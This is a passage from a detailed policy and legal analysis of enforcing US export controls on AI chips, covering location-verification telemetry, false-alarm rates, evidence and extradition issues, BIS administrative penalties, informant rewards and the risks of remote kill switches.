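The June amendment would require Commerce to begin studying possible mechanisms the day the act became law. Commerce would have 210 days from that day to report its recommendations to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027, the proposed regulations in late September and the final rule by the end of the year.

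Commerce could choose ping-based verification, periodic on-site audits, a reliable company's certification that all its chips are accounted for, or another method that works with "significant confidence". It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A Singapore reseller with no track record might have to accept location checks, while an American cloud provider might only have to certify its inventory. A company that certifies its inventory would have to show that it kept secure control of the chips throughout their use, repair and disposal.

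Certification has one legal advantage over telemetry, though it may seem like the weakest choice because it relies on the company's honesty. A named company makes an explicit statement, so if the statement is false, prosecutors can ask who approved it without first establishing which computer produced it.

Rehman criticises the option of "periodic" audits because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The alleged display of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports this criticism. But the wording does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

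Rehman's other main objection is to the timetable. Commerce would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so improvements might not arrive until four years after the act became law. The May 2025 bill allowed one year for the assessment and obliged Commerce to require any mechanism it found appropriate. The June amendment only permits it to do so. Commerce could move faster, but AI chips may become obsolete within four years, and smugglers can change their methods in much less time.

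### Records, violations and waivers

The June amendment would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. This would give BIS the legal basis for the central register that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory, and BIS would need one to notice chips that never report.

To build the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. The original bill applied this power only to companies with an export licence or other authorization. The broader wording matters because suppliers shipped Megaspeed's chips without a licence. The amendment would also apply ECRA's confidentiality rules, which should give customers some protection against having their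 sites made public.

Any violation of the act, or of a regulation or licence issued under it, would count as a violation of ECRA. It would carry the same penalties as existing export offences, including up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Commerce would not need a new system of fines, but it would need to write the duties clearly enough that a company could tell when it had broken them.

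Commerce could also waive any of the act's requirements. It would first have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and conclude that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A July 2025 House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) required only seven days' notice, so lawmakers would now have more time to object. They would still need to pass further legislation to stop the waiver.

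### Kill switches and hardware changes

The June amendment's rules of construction bar anyone from interpreting the act as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area, or anything else that may hinder how the chip works. They also bar interpreting it as directing Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

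These provisions limit what the act requires but do not clearly forbid such features. A separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under ECRA. A future administration might try to use those powers to demand more than the act does, and chipmakers would presumably argue that Congress had shown it did not want that.

The original bill would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them. The June amendment does not include that study. A smuggler who defeated the location check would therefore keep a fully working chip and could be punished only through the law.

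Avoiding hardware changes has a similar drawback. Commerce can use existing chips and firmware, which makes a one-year deadline more realistic, but it has to rely on keys that Nvidia did not design to withstand an advanced physical attack. The amendment requires later assessments of how much it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, which should show whether better hardware is worth paying for.

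### Whether the act binds the user who lies

Most of the new duties would probably fall on chip designers and exporters. The May 2025 bill placed the reporting duty on whoever held the export licence or other authorization. The June amendment does not say who would have to report, but it would require Commerce to invite public comment on the question. The amendment protects companies that only manufacture chips, so Taiwan's TSMC would not become responsible for the mechanisms on chips Nvidia designed.

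Neither version contains a simple ban on falsifying a chip's data. The user would be directly bound if it held a licence, if Commerce's regulations named data-centre operators, or if Commerce demanded information from it for the register. An operator that guards its own servers is arguably involved in "physical security" and "oversight", but a customer who rents the servers remotely might not be.

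A user outside those groups could still be liable under the existing EAR. If the act required an exporter to report and the user gave the exporter false locations, the user would be misleading BIS through another person. BIS could also charge the user with causing the exporter to violate its duty to report. These charges should work, but BIS would have to trace the false information through the exporter and show what the user did.

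Commerce could simplify enforcement by adding one sentence to the final rule that forbids anyone to falsify, disable or bypass a required chip security mechanism. Breaking that rule would be an ECRA violation in itself, even if BIS could not yet prove that the chip had gone to China. The sentence should include an exception for repairs and authorized security testing, since both can involve switching a mechanism off.

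## Tracing a false report to the person responsible

Even with a clear ban on falsifying telemetry, BIS would have to prove that a report was wrong, that someone made it wrong on purpose, and who that person was. A fast ping reply can contradict a claimed location, but investigators would need other evidence of intent, such as a message telling a technician to leave an old site label in place. That message might not show where the servers went.

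Whether a report is wrong, whether someone falsified it, and who did so are separate questions. Suppose 500 servers report that they are in Johor, and an inspector finds empty racks there. The reports are wrong, but the operator may have sold the servers to a firm in Penang, also in Malaysia, and forgotten to update the label. If the servers turn up in Shenzhen, the person who shipped them may not be the person who falsified the reports.

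### Innocent explanations

Several ordinary events can look like diversion:

| Cause | What BIS would see | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Network rerouting | Replies from a whole site slow down together | The internet provider's records, and similar delays for its other customers |
| Outage | A whole site stops reporting, then returns | A power or network company's fault report |
| Repair | A few chips stop reporting, then return | Service tickets and courier receipts |
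| Replaced part | One chip disappears and an unknown one appears in the same server | The manufacturer's record of receiving the broken chip |
| Resale with poor records | Chips stop reporting, or report from an unexpected site | The sales contract, and a live check at the new site |
| Faulty landmark server | Chips belonging to unrelated customers fail together | Timings from other landmarks |

An operator can write its own service ticket, so records from an outside company are usually better evidence.

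*AI Compute Governance* timed replies from two cloud companies' servers to a location in British Columbia and found that one company's replies took several times longer than the other's. An honest owner could therefore pass a location check on one route and fail it on another.

An attack can also make the checking system fail. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or manipulate network delays. Thousands of honest users' chips might then fail the check at once.

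### How many alarms would be false

Suppose smugglers have diverted 2% of 100,000 exported chips. A location check flags 90% of the diverted chips, but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. BIS then runs a second check, with the same error rates, on every chip the first one flagged:

| | Chips | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Not diverted | 98,000 | 4,900 | 245 |
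| Share of flagged chips that are diverted | | 27% | 87% |

The first check correctly classifies about 95% of chips, yet nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. Honest chips outnumber diverted ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the diverted chips do. The second check removes most of the false alarms but raises the number of missed diverted chips from 200 to 380.

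The 87% figure holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. A second ping over the same slow connection would mostly flag the same honest chips. If half of the 4,900 false alarms had a cause that also made the chip fail the second check, about 2,570 honest chips would fail both, and only 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

Checks that look unrelated can share a source of error. A ping and a site visit use different equipment, but both may rely on the same register of owners. If nobody recorded a resale, the ping will place the chip somewhere unexpected and the inspector will find it missing from the old site. Combining a chip's fingerprint with its reply time, as Alpay and Alpay do, has a similar weakness because the host computer can interfere with both measurements. A carrier's delivery record would be a better second check, since neither the host nor the register produced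 it.

How often an alarm is right also depends on how common diversion is. If smugglers had diverted 20% of the chips sold through a group of suspicious resellers, 82% of the alarms from a single check would be right. If they had diverted only 0.2%, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be right. BIS would therefore waste less time by starting with risky buyers.

IAPS suggested that regulators use location data to focus their investigations, and these figures support that. Even after two independent checks, about one in eight flagged chips would be where it should be. BIS would still have to find out who had moved the others.

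### Evidence that someone meant to mislead

Recent smuggling cases show what evidence of intent can look like. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises three of them and does not mention telemetry in any. In the case of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, prosecutors pointed to about $1 million from a Chinese company that was not among the listed customers. ALX started up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, and it failed an end-use check in Singapore.

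Prosecutors in Florida accuse four people of buying chips through a front company called Janford Realtor and faking contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand. In Operation Gatekeeper, which involved at least $160 million in chips, people in US warehouses allegedly relabelled the chips with a fictitious brand and declared them as "adapters". One defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

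Payments like these would be just as useful in a telemetry case. An operator that had forgotten to update a label would have no reason to receive a large sum from a buyer in Shenzhen. Timing can help too, for example if someone edited the label the night before an audit. The operator's response to questions can also help, since an honest operator can usually offer a live check or say who now has the servers.

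Investigators can order a company to preserve documents, subpoena its records, interview staff and sometimes copy whole computer systems. They need to move quickly because Fleet Intelligence keeps data for only 365 days by default, while federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. Avellar and Grunewald note that the current record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, so BIS would have to extend those rules to ensure companies keep the logs.

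### Who could have done it

The operator is the obvious suspect when servers have disappeared, because it controls both the building and the reporting software. Shipping orders and payments into the operator's accounts would point to its managers.

An employee might instead have taken a bribe and hidden the scheme from the company. Private payments, deleted messages and logins outside working hours would support that explanation. The company may still be liable, since US law generally holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit.

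A tenant who rents a whole machine may control its operating system, which could let them stop the monitoring software. The tenant might do this to hide what the chips are computing, but could not easily remove the server from the building. Investigators could check whether a gap in the reports falls within the rental period.

A reseller is a more likely suspect if the recorded buyer never had the servers. The reseller may have invented the buyer or left the machines registered to their previous owner. Investigators can then compare the serial numbers on the reseller's invoices with those in the register.

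An intruder with a stolen password could alter reports, perhaps to get a competitor into trouble. Malware or a login from an unfamiliar address would support this explanation, but a dishonest operator could also blame a hacker. The best test is whether the servers are still on site, because a hacker can change a site label remotely but cannot remove the servers.

Access logs help narrow the list of suspects. Morrison Foerster advises cloud providers to record who used their systems, when and from where. But a log identifies only an account, and several technicians may share its password. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a copyright claim against a man needed more than the allegation that he was the registered subscriber of an internet address used for piracy. He ran a care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. Investigators who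 trace a false report to an administrator account would likewise need door records, phone data or a witness to show who was using it.

### Using telemetry in court

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors have to show that a record is what they say it is. A digital signature helps because it reveals any change made after signing. If someone entered a false site label before signing, the signature only proves that the label hasn't changed since.

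Prosecutors also need a chain of custody, which is an account of who has held the evidence and how they protected it. Hashes make this easier for digital records, because a court can accept a copy if a qualified person certifies that its hash matches the original's. Alpay and Alpay also hash the measuring program, its settings and a summary of the results. They record an identifier for each public network measurement, so an outside expert can download the timings and recalculate the location. A defendant could use the same record to look for mistakes.

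The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, and it applies differently to typed and measured locations. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth from coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The judges said that a pin placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. A measured reply time resembles the automatic pin, while a site name typed by the operator resembles the hand-placed one. The operator still could not use the rule to keep a false site name out of court, because prosecutors would offer the name to show that it was false.

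An expert would have to explain what a reply time shows about a chip's location. Before allowing the testimony, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them properly. Judges often ask whether the method has been tested and how often it goes wrong. An expert could easily defend a method that relies only on the speed of light, but defending one that relies on typical internet delays would require error rates from many real data centres, which nobody has published.

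The defence could also ask whether someone had extracted the chip's key, which Tee and Happel consider possible, or why the expert had discarded an inconvenient timing. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, and the defence could ask how it weighs them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in what the records show. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That third party should also be a more convincing witness than Nvidia.

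Disclosing the method to the defence creates a harder problem, because smugglers could learn from it. In *United States v. Budziak* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the trial judge had wrongly denied the defendant information about the FBI software used against him. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI refused to reveal how it had identified visitors to a hidden website. The judge excluded the resulting evidence in 2016, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2017.

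A judge can limit the damage from disclosure by letting only the defence's lawyers and experts see sensitive details. Prosecutors could also treat telemetry as a lead and build their case on payments, shipping records and witnesses. That would reduce the need to disclose the method but might not remove it. Prosecutors must still give the defence important evidence in its favour, which could include a history of false alarms from the same landmark.

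### Evidence and suspects abroad

Many of the documents and witnesses will be outside the United States. The EAR apply to foreign resellers, but American agents cannot search an office in Johor without Malaysia's consent. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because the tracing requires company records and possibly inspections.

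Telemetry avoids part of this problem if a copy goes to a server in the United States, where BIS can subpoena it. Sellers can also obtain some evidence through contracts, and Morrison Foerster recommends terms that give the seller audit rights and require customers to cooperate with end-use checks. Such a contract is much less useful against a shell company that has already closed. Its registered director may be someone who was paid to sign papers and knows nothing about the chips, so investigators would have to trace payments to find the real owner.

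Chinese law makes it difficult to trace a false report when the records are in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. American courts can order a company to produce documents despite such a law. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. But those banks had business in the United States to protect, and a small broker in Shenzhen probably would not, so it would have less reason to comply.

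Other countries' data-localisation laws require certain data to stay within their borders. These laws mostly concern personal or sensitive data, so they are more likely to cover an access log with employees' names than a chip's temperature readings. An operator might have to keep the log in the country, where American investigators would need local help to get it.

China is also unlikely to welcome location checks on chips in its territory. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator met Nvidia over "serious security issues". The regulator cited claims that the company's chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown feature, which Nvidia denies.

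Identifying a suspect may not be enough to bring them to trial. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it has none with China and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Extradition usually also requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which could be a problem if the other country has no comparable export control. Malaysia made this condition easier to meet in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips.

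Prosecutors can sometimes get around the requirement by charging fraud. The United States accused Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, of misleading the bank HSBC about her company's business in Iran. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct would also be fraud in Canada, even though Canada did not have the same sanctions. Wire fraud charges against a user who lied to Nvidia might meet the requirement in the same way. Extradition can also be slow. Meng fought it in Canada for almost three years before reaching an agreement with US prosecutors and going home.

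Another government may be willing to prosecute the lie itself. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Local police have far better access to the offices and witnesses, and nobody has to be extradited.

If a suspect stays out of reach, American prosecutors can file an indictment and wait. They generally cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant, but the time limit for bringing charges pauses while someone is fleeing from justice. An indictment does not recover the servers, but it makes travel risky for someone like Steven Chang, the absent defendant in the Super Micro case.

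### Who should have to explain a failed check

Because so much of the evidence is abroad or under the user's control, the most practical remedy is to require an explanation whenever a check cannot confirm a chip's location. The June amendment would allow Commerce to do this.

Hoefer objects that tracking would burden responsible American companies with unproven technology and false positives, while sophisticated smugglers would carry on. That burden could be substantial, given the 4,900 false alarms in the example. Shao (2026), in a law journal note on the May 2025 bill, adds that ambiguous wording and weak enforcement provisions could harm the chip industry without achieving the bill's aims. A small operator with a poor connection might fail repeatedly and have to pay for inspections that a large cloud company could easily afford.

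The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, considers it an advantage that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. A company can usually find this out more easily than the government can. An operator in Johor can find out in an hour whether its router has failed, while BIS might need weeks to arrange a visit.

The number of chips also overstates the work involved. If 5,000 chips in one building fail the check because their internet provider has changed a route, the operator has to write only one explanation. Commerce could suspend the duty to report when a landmark server fails, and could require a second, different check before a company had to report. The second check would cut the number of wrongly flagged chips in the earlier example from 4,900 to 245, if the two checks were independent.

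Treating a failed check as proof of smuggling would still be unfair. The duty should require the operator to explain the failure, while BIS or prosecutors would have to prove any diversion or deliberate falsehood. An operator that ignored a clear request could face a penalty for not answering. A false alarm should also not shut down a data centre, because the June amendment does not call for a kill switch.

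The duty would be hardest on honest owners near a border. R Street Institute points out that countries using smuggled chips could put them in places where a location estimate is ambiguous. Requiring an explanation for every ambiguous result would remove that advantage, but honest owners nearby would have to explain their results just as often. Commerce could let those owners explain only changes in their usual readings once they had passed a physical inspection, but BIS or accredited auditors would need enough inspectors.

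Someone also has to remain responsible for a chip after it is resold, or each company could say that another should have noticed it was missing. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however often it is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Honest resellers would have more paperwork because they would have to report every sale to it, but investigators would know whom to ask even when a sale went unreported.

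## Penalties that do not need a court

When an operator won't explain why its chips stopped reporting, prosecutors may have no way to reach the people who know. BIS and the companies that sell the chips can still penalise the operator, usually within days or weeks, because its data centre depends on them for licences, new hardware, repairs and software. They need less proof than a prosecutor does, so they are also more likely to punish someone innocent.

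| Response | Who imposes it | Speed | Evidence needed | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair deadline and inspection | BIS through a licence, or the seller through a contract | Days | A missing or failed report | Explain the failure or show the chips |
| Suspended or revoked licence | BIS | Immediate | No fixed standard | Appeal to a Commerce under secretary within 45 days |
| Temporary denial order | BIS | Days or weeks | Signs of an imminent violation | Appeal to an administrative law judge, then the under secretary |
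| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Weeks or months | "Specific and articulable facts" | Written request for removal |
| Refusal of chips or support | The seller | Immediate | Whatever the contract requires | Negotiation or a lawsuit |
| Certificate revocation | The chip designer | Hours | No public standard | No public procedure |
| Deposit or damages | The seller, with a court or arbitrator if disputed | Weeks for a deposit, often over a year for damages | A breach of contract | Court or arbitration |

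### Deadlines and inspections

An honest operator needs little more than staff time to meet a deadline for restoring reporting. If the operator misses the deadline, an inspection can follow, in person or by video, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

American officials normally need the host government's consent to inspect, but BIS can restrict exports to companies it is unable to check. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose reliability it could not confirm. Suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for a company on this list, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping it goods that need no licence. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the list if a foreign government has held up a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List.

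This can hurt a company whose only problem is a slow government. The Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics had two units on the Unverified List from February 2022, and BIS removed the second only in December, after officials had completed their checks. The process is also too slow to stop a smuggler, who could empty a data centre in much less than 120 days. Sellers can move faster if their contracts let them inspect. Nvidia says it will keep checking customer sites after shipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

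### Licences with conditions

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, and an appeal does not normally pause the decision. Revocation stops future shipments but does not bring back chips already delivered, so it hurts a growing company most. It can also leave an exporter with unsold servers and the data centre's customers without the capacity they were promised. A gentler option is to block new chips but allow repairs.

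If supplying a customer doesn't require a licence, BIS can impose that requirement by writing to the supplier. This is quick, but the letter binds only the suppliers who receive it.

BIS can also use conditional licensing, which gives companies easier access to chips if they accept better verification. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes cutting the yearly limit on what a company in certain countries can import without a licence, from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200. Companies could still import the full 1,700 if the chips had security features that BIS had approved. At the price Burga used, $25,000 a chip, approval would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in extra sales to each customer.

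Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. The big American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. His plan would require chip companies to prove that their security features work, because BIS lacks the staff to test every one. BIS could withdraw its approval if a feature proved easy to defeat, but that would affect every customer waiting for that model, including honest ones.

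The import allowance Burga wanted to change belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. BIS and the Commerce Department have, however, attached monitoring conditions to several other rules and approvals:

| Date | Rule or approval | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, for approved data-centre companies | Ability to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, possibly by timing their replies | Never enforced, and formally rescinded in November 2026 |
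| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting measures, with few public details | Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| January 2026 | Licences for H200 chips bound for China | Records of downstream users, disclosure of expected remote users and testing in a US laboratory | Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips |
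| November 2026 | Exception for US-headquartered buyers in five higher-risk countries | Reports by the exporter | In force |

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to rewarding telemetry, but nobody has yet seen how well such rewards would work. The H200 licences also went against the advice of Burga, who would not give China easier access to chips in return for security features, because a government could help users defeat them. In the think-tank memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) likewise doubt that BIS can audit the licence conditions once the chips are in China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia no longer sells H200s under these licences, so they may never be properly tested.

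### Denial orders and the Entity List

A denial order bars a company from taking part in transactions involving goods subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying it with those goods or servicing the ones it has. BIS can issue a temporary order without hearing from the company first if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. It can show this without predicting the date of the violation, by pointing to past conduct that was deliberate, covert and likely to happen again. The conduct of a company caught falsifying telemetry would fit that description.

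A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. If the company appeals, an administrative law judge has ten working days to make a recommendation, and the under secretary then has five to decide. BIS can extend the order to related companies, which makes it harder for the owner to carry on under another name.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how severe a denial order can be. In 2017 ZTE settled a case about illegal exports to Iran and North Korea, and the settlement included a suspended seven-year denial order. BIS activated the order in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The order also hurt ZTE's American suppliers and tens of thousands of employees, most of whom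 had nothing to do with the lie.

Adding a company to the Entity List takes longer, but the listing has no expiry date. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. Obstructing an end-use check or misleading officials during one is among the listed grounds. ECRA rules out most ordinary court challenges, so a company added by mistake depends largely on persuading the same committee to remove it.

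Listing a company doesn't stop it from using the chips it already has, and a smuggler can evade the listing by setting up a new company. In June 2024, BIS tried to prevent such evasion by listing eight Hong Kong addresses that many shell companies had used. Honest companies at those addresses then faced the same restrictions.

BIS can protect some bystanders with exceptions. After it added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, BIS issued a temporary licence that let rural American phone companies keep their Huawei networks running. It could issue a similar licence for a hospital that rented computing power from a suspect data centre.

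The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens penalties for whole countries. If a government tolerates evasion of the November rule, Commerce may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Such penalties might persuade a government to allow inspections, but they would also punish local companies that had followed the rules. Richard Rudometkin, the server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that the November rule could end up "vilifying an entire region".

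### Refusing chips, parts and support

A seller can stop supplying a customer the same day it suspects them. Nvidia already attaches conditions to its supply. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join its monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also reportedly demands that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

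*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Adding a similar term for a data centre that stops reporting would be a small step. Nvidia has not announced a start date for its monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

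Losing access to new chips could ruin a neocloud whose competitors keep upgrading. Losing access to spare parts matters less at first, because few chips fail in any one year. Withholding software updates is a poor penalty because it would expose tenants to security flaws, so sellers should keep providing security fixes unless a denial order forbids it.

Nvidia has not published its new supply requirements, so a neocloud that it refuses to supply may not know what it did wrong. The refusal may also fail to cut off the buyer's supply, since Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to it. A BIS order, by contrast, binds every supplier.

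### Revoking a chip's certificate

Nvidia can revoke the certificate that shows a chip is genuine. The chip would then fail attestation but still work, so revocation would mostly affect buyers and tenants who require a valid certificate. It could lower the resale value of stolen chips, although a buyer in China who knows they are smuggled might not care.

Revoking a chip's certificate to punish diversion could backfire, because verifiers would no longer trust the chip's replies, which might have helped to locate it. Investigators would do better to leave the certificate alone and mark the chip as missing in a central register, unless they think someone has extracted the key. A register entry would also be easier to correct if the chip had an innocent new owner. Revoking a certificate higher up the chain would be much worse, because every chip that depended on it would fail verification.

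### Deposits and damages

A seller could write penalties for missing reports into the contract, but suing a foreign customer for damages is slow, and a shell company may have no money left. A deposit avoids both problems because the buyer pays before the chips arrive. A 10% deposit on 4,000 chips at $30,000 each would be $12 million. A large cloud company could afford that, but a small honest one might have to borrow it.

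Courts in the United States and Singapore can refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above the seller's likely loss, so the contract should tie the amount to real costs such as investigation and legal fees. The seller should not decide whether to keep the money, because wanting the cash or the customer's next order could bias its decision. An independent escrow agent could hold the deposit and release it after an inspection. ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee to process licence applications, so a private deposit would be legally safer than one paid to BIS.

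### Rewards for informants

A technician who helped load servers onto a lorry can tell investigators more than they could learn from a month of missing readings. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would pay informants between 10% and 30% of any fine the government collected because of their information. On a $60 million fine, that would be $6 million to $18 million. Foreigners could claim the reward, and informants could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to be paid.

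The bill would give Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. To receive an award, informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, which should discourage competitors from inventing accusations. Compliance staff and internal auditors could usually claim an award only if they had reported the problem internally and waited 120 days. They could claim sooner if, for example, they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation.

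The reward depends on the government collecting a fine, so someone who exposed a shell company with no assets might get nothing. Informants abroad would also have less protection. The bill would let employees sue for reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated, but only in an American court, which may have little power over a Malaysian employer.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (Office of Representative Tom Kean, 2025) announced a House version. The Senate bill was still pending in the House in June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), and there have been no public reports of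 a House vote since. It is not among the chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe in the defence bill.

### Remote disabling

None of these penalties stops a smuggled chip from working. Remote disabling would, and engineers could design it in several ways:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The chip shuts down when it receives a signed order | A smuggler can keep the chip offline |
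| Renewable licence | The chip slows or stops unless it receives a new signed permission before the old one expires | A failed renewal could shut down an honest owner |
| Bandwidth limit | The chip keeps working but exchanges data slowly with other chips, which hampers the training of large AI models | The chip remains useful for smaller jobs |

A renewable licence is the most promising penalty against smugglers because they could not avoid it by staying offline. The owner could load each permission from a file, so the licence would work even in a data centre without an internet connection. But the chip would need a reliable way to measure time or use, and enough physical protection to stop anyone from bypassing the check. Burga's draft rule would have accepted location checks after 60 days but throttling only after ten months, and he warned that some mechanisms might need years of research.

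Disabling chips could work where American law cannot, because BIS would not need to find the smuggler, extradite anyone or prove who falsified a report. Owners have used the same approach against theft. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, someone locked the machines remotely, so they were unusable when they reached Chechnya.

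The comparison is less helpful for AI chips because the dealer knew which machines were missing, whereas a location check often would not reliably identify the diverted chips. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, automatic disabling after a single check would have shut down nearly three legitimate chips for every diverted one. Waiting for a second, independent check would have spared most of the legitimate chips, but the remaining mistakes could still interrupt work for many innocent tenants.

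Security is an even bigger problem. Anyone who stole the key used to sign stop commands might be able to shut down data centres around the world. An attack on the renewal system could have the same effect once the permissions ran out. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would create permanent weaknesses. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a US government design from 1993 that would have let officials decrypt private phone calls. Researchers found a flaw in the chip, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

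Reber's argument is strong but not decisive. Nvidia already signs the firmware its chips run, so a thief who stole the signing key might be able to do serious damage today. A disabling feature would still make such an attack easier and would give governments a reason to demand access to it.

Foreign buyers would also have to trust the United States not to use a shutdown feature in a trade dispute. Even the possibility of tracking has alarmed China's internet regulator. Tang and Tran argue that each new layer of monitoring can shorten how long American companies keep their influence over China's AI industry. A shutdown feature would give customers a much stronger reason to buy chips elsewhere.

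These objections help explain why the Chip Security Act's June amendment does not require a kill switch. Its sponsors also wanted a system that could use existing hardware within a year, and secure disabling probably could not do that.

For now, the risks of a remote shutdown mechanism outweigh the benefits. A government-backed smuggler would have unlimited time to attack it, and honest owners would risk having their chips shut down by mistake. If later chips have much better physical protection, BIS could test renewable licences on a few high-risk exports. Each licence would last for months, and no single company or agency would control the signing key.

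### A data centre that stops reporting

Suppose a company in Johor runs 500 servers, each with eight chips, under a BIS licence that requires daily reports. Its contract with the seller includes inspection rights and a $12 million deposit. One morning, 100 servers stop reporting within an hour.

| Day | What investigators know | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 servers are silent | The seller sends an automatic notice, and tenants notice no change |
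| 3 | The company blames a broken network switch but has no repair record | The seller pauses new shipments, and BIS picks ten silent servers for a live video and attestation check |
| 7 | The company can show only four of the ten | BIS suspends the licence and asks Malaysia to allow an inspection |
| 14 | Inspectors find that 60 servers are gone, and a carrier's records show similar crates leaving for Hong Kong | BIS issues a temporary denial order, with an exception for repairs that existing tenants need |
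| 90 | The company still won't say who has the servers, and company records link its owner to a suspected smuggler | The committee adds the company to the Entity List, and the seller claims the deposit |

The company could have stopped this process at several points. If it had produced its internet provider's fault report on day 3 and the servers had come back online, nobody would have imposed a penalty. If it had sold the 60 servers to a firm in Penang without permission, BIS could have confirmed their location with a live check and settled for a fine.

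If the servers are in Shenzhen, the denial order will not recover them. At $30,000 each, their chips are worth about $14.4 million, slightly more than the deposit. But the order makes it illegal to supply replacements, and the company would risk further penalties by moving any of its remaining 440 servers. If a technician later came forward with the shipping instructions, BIS could refer the case to prosecutors and keep the restrictions in place while they prepared charges.

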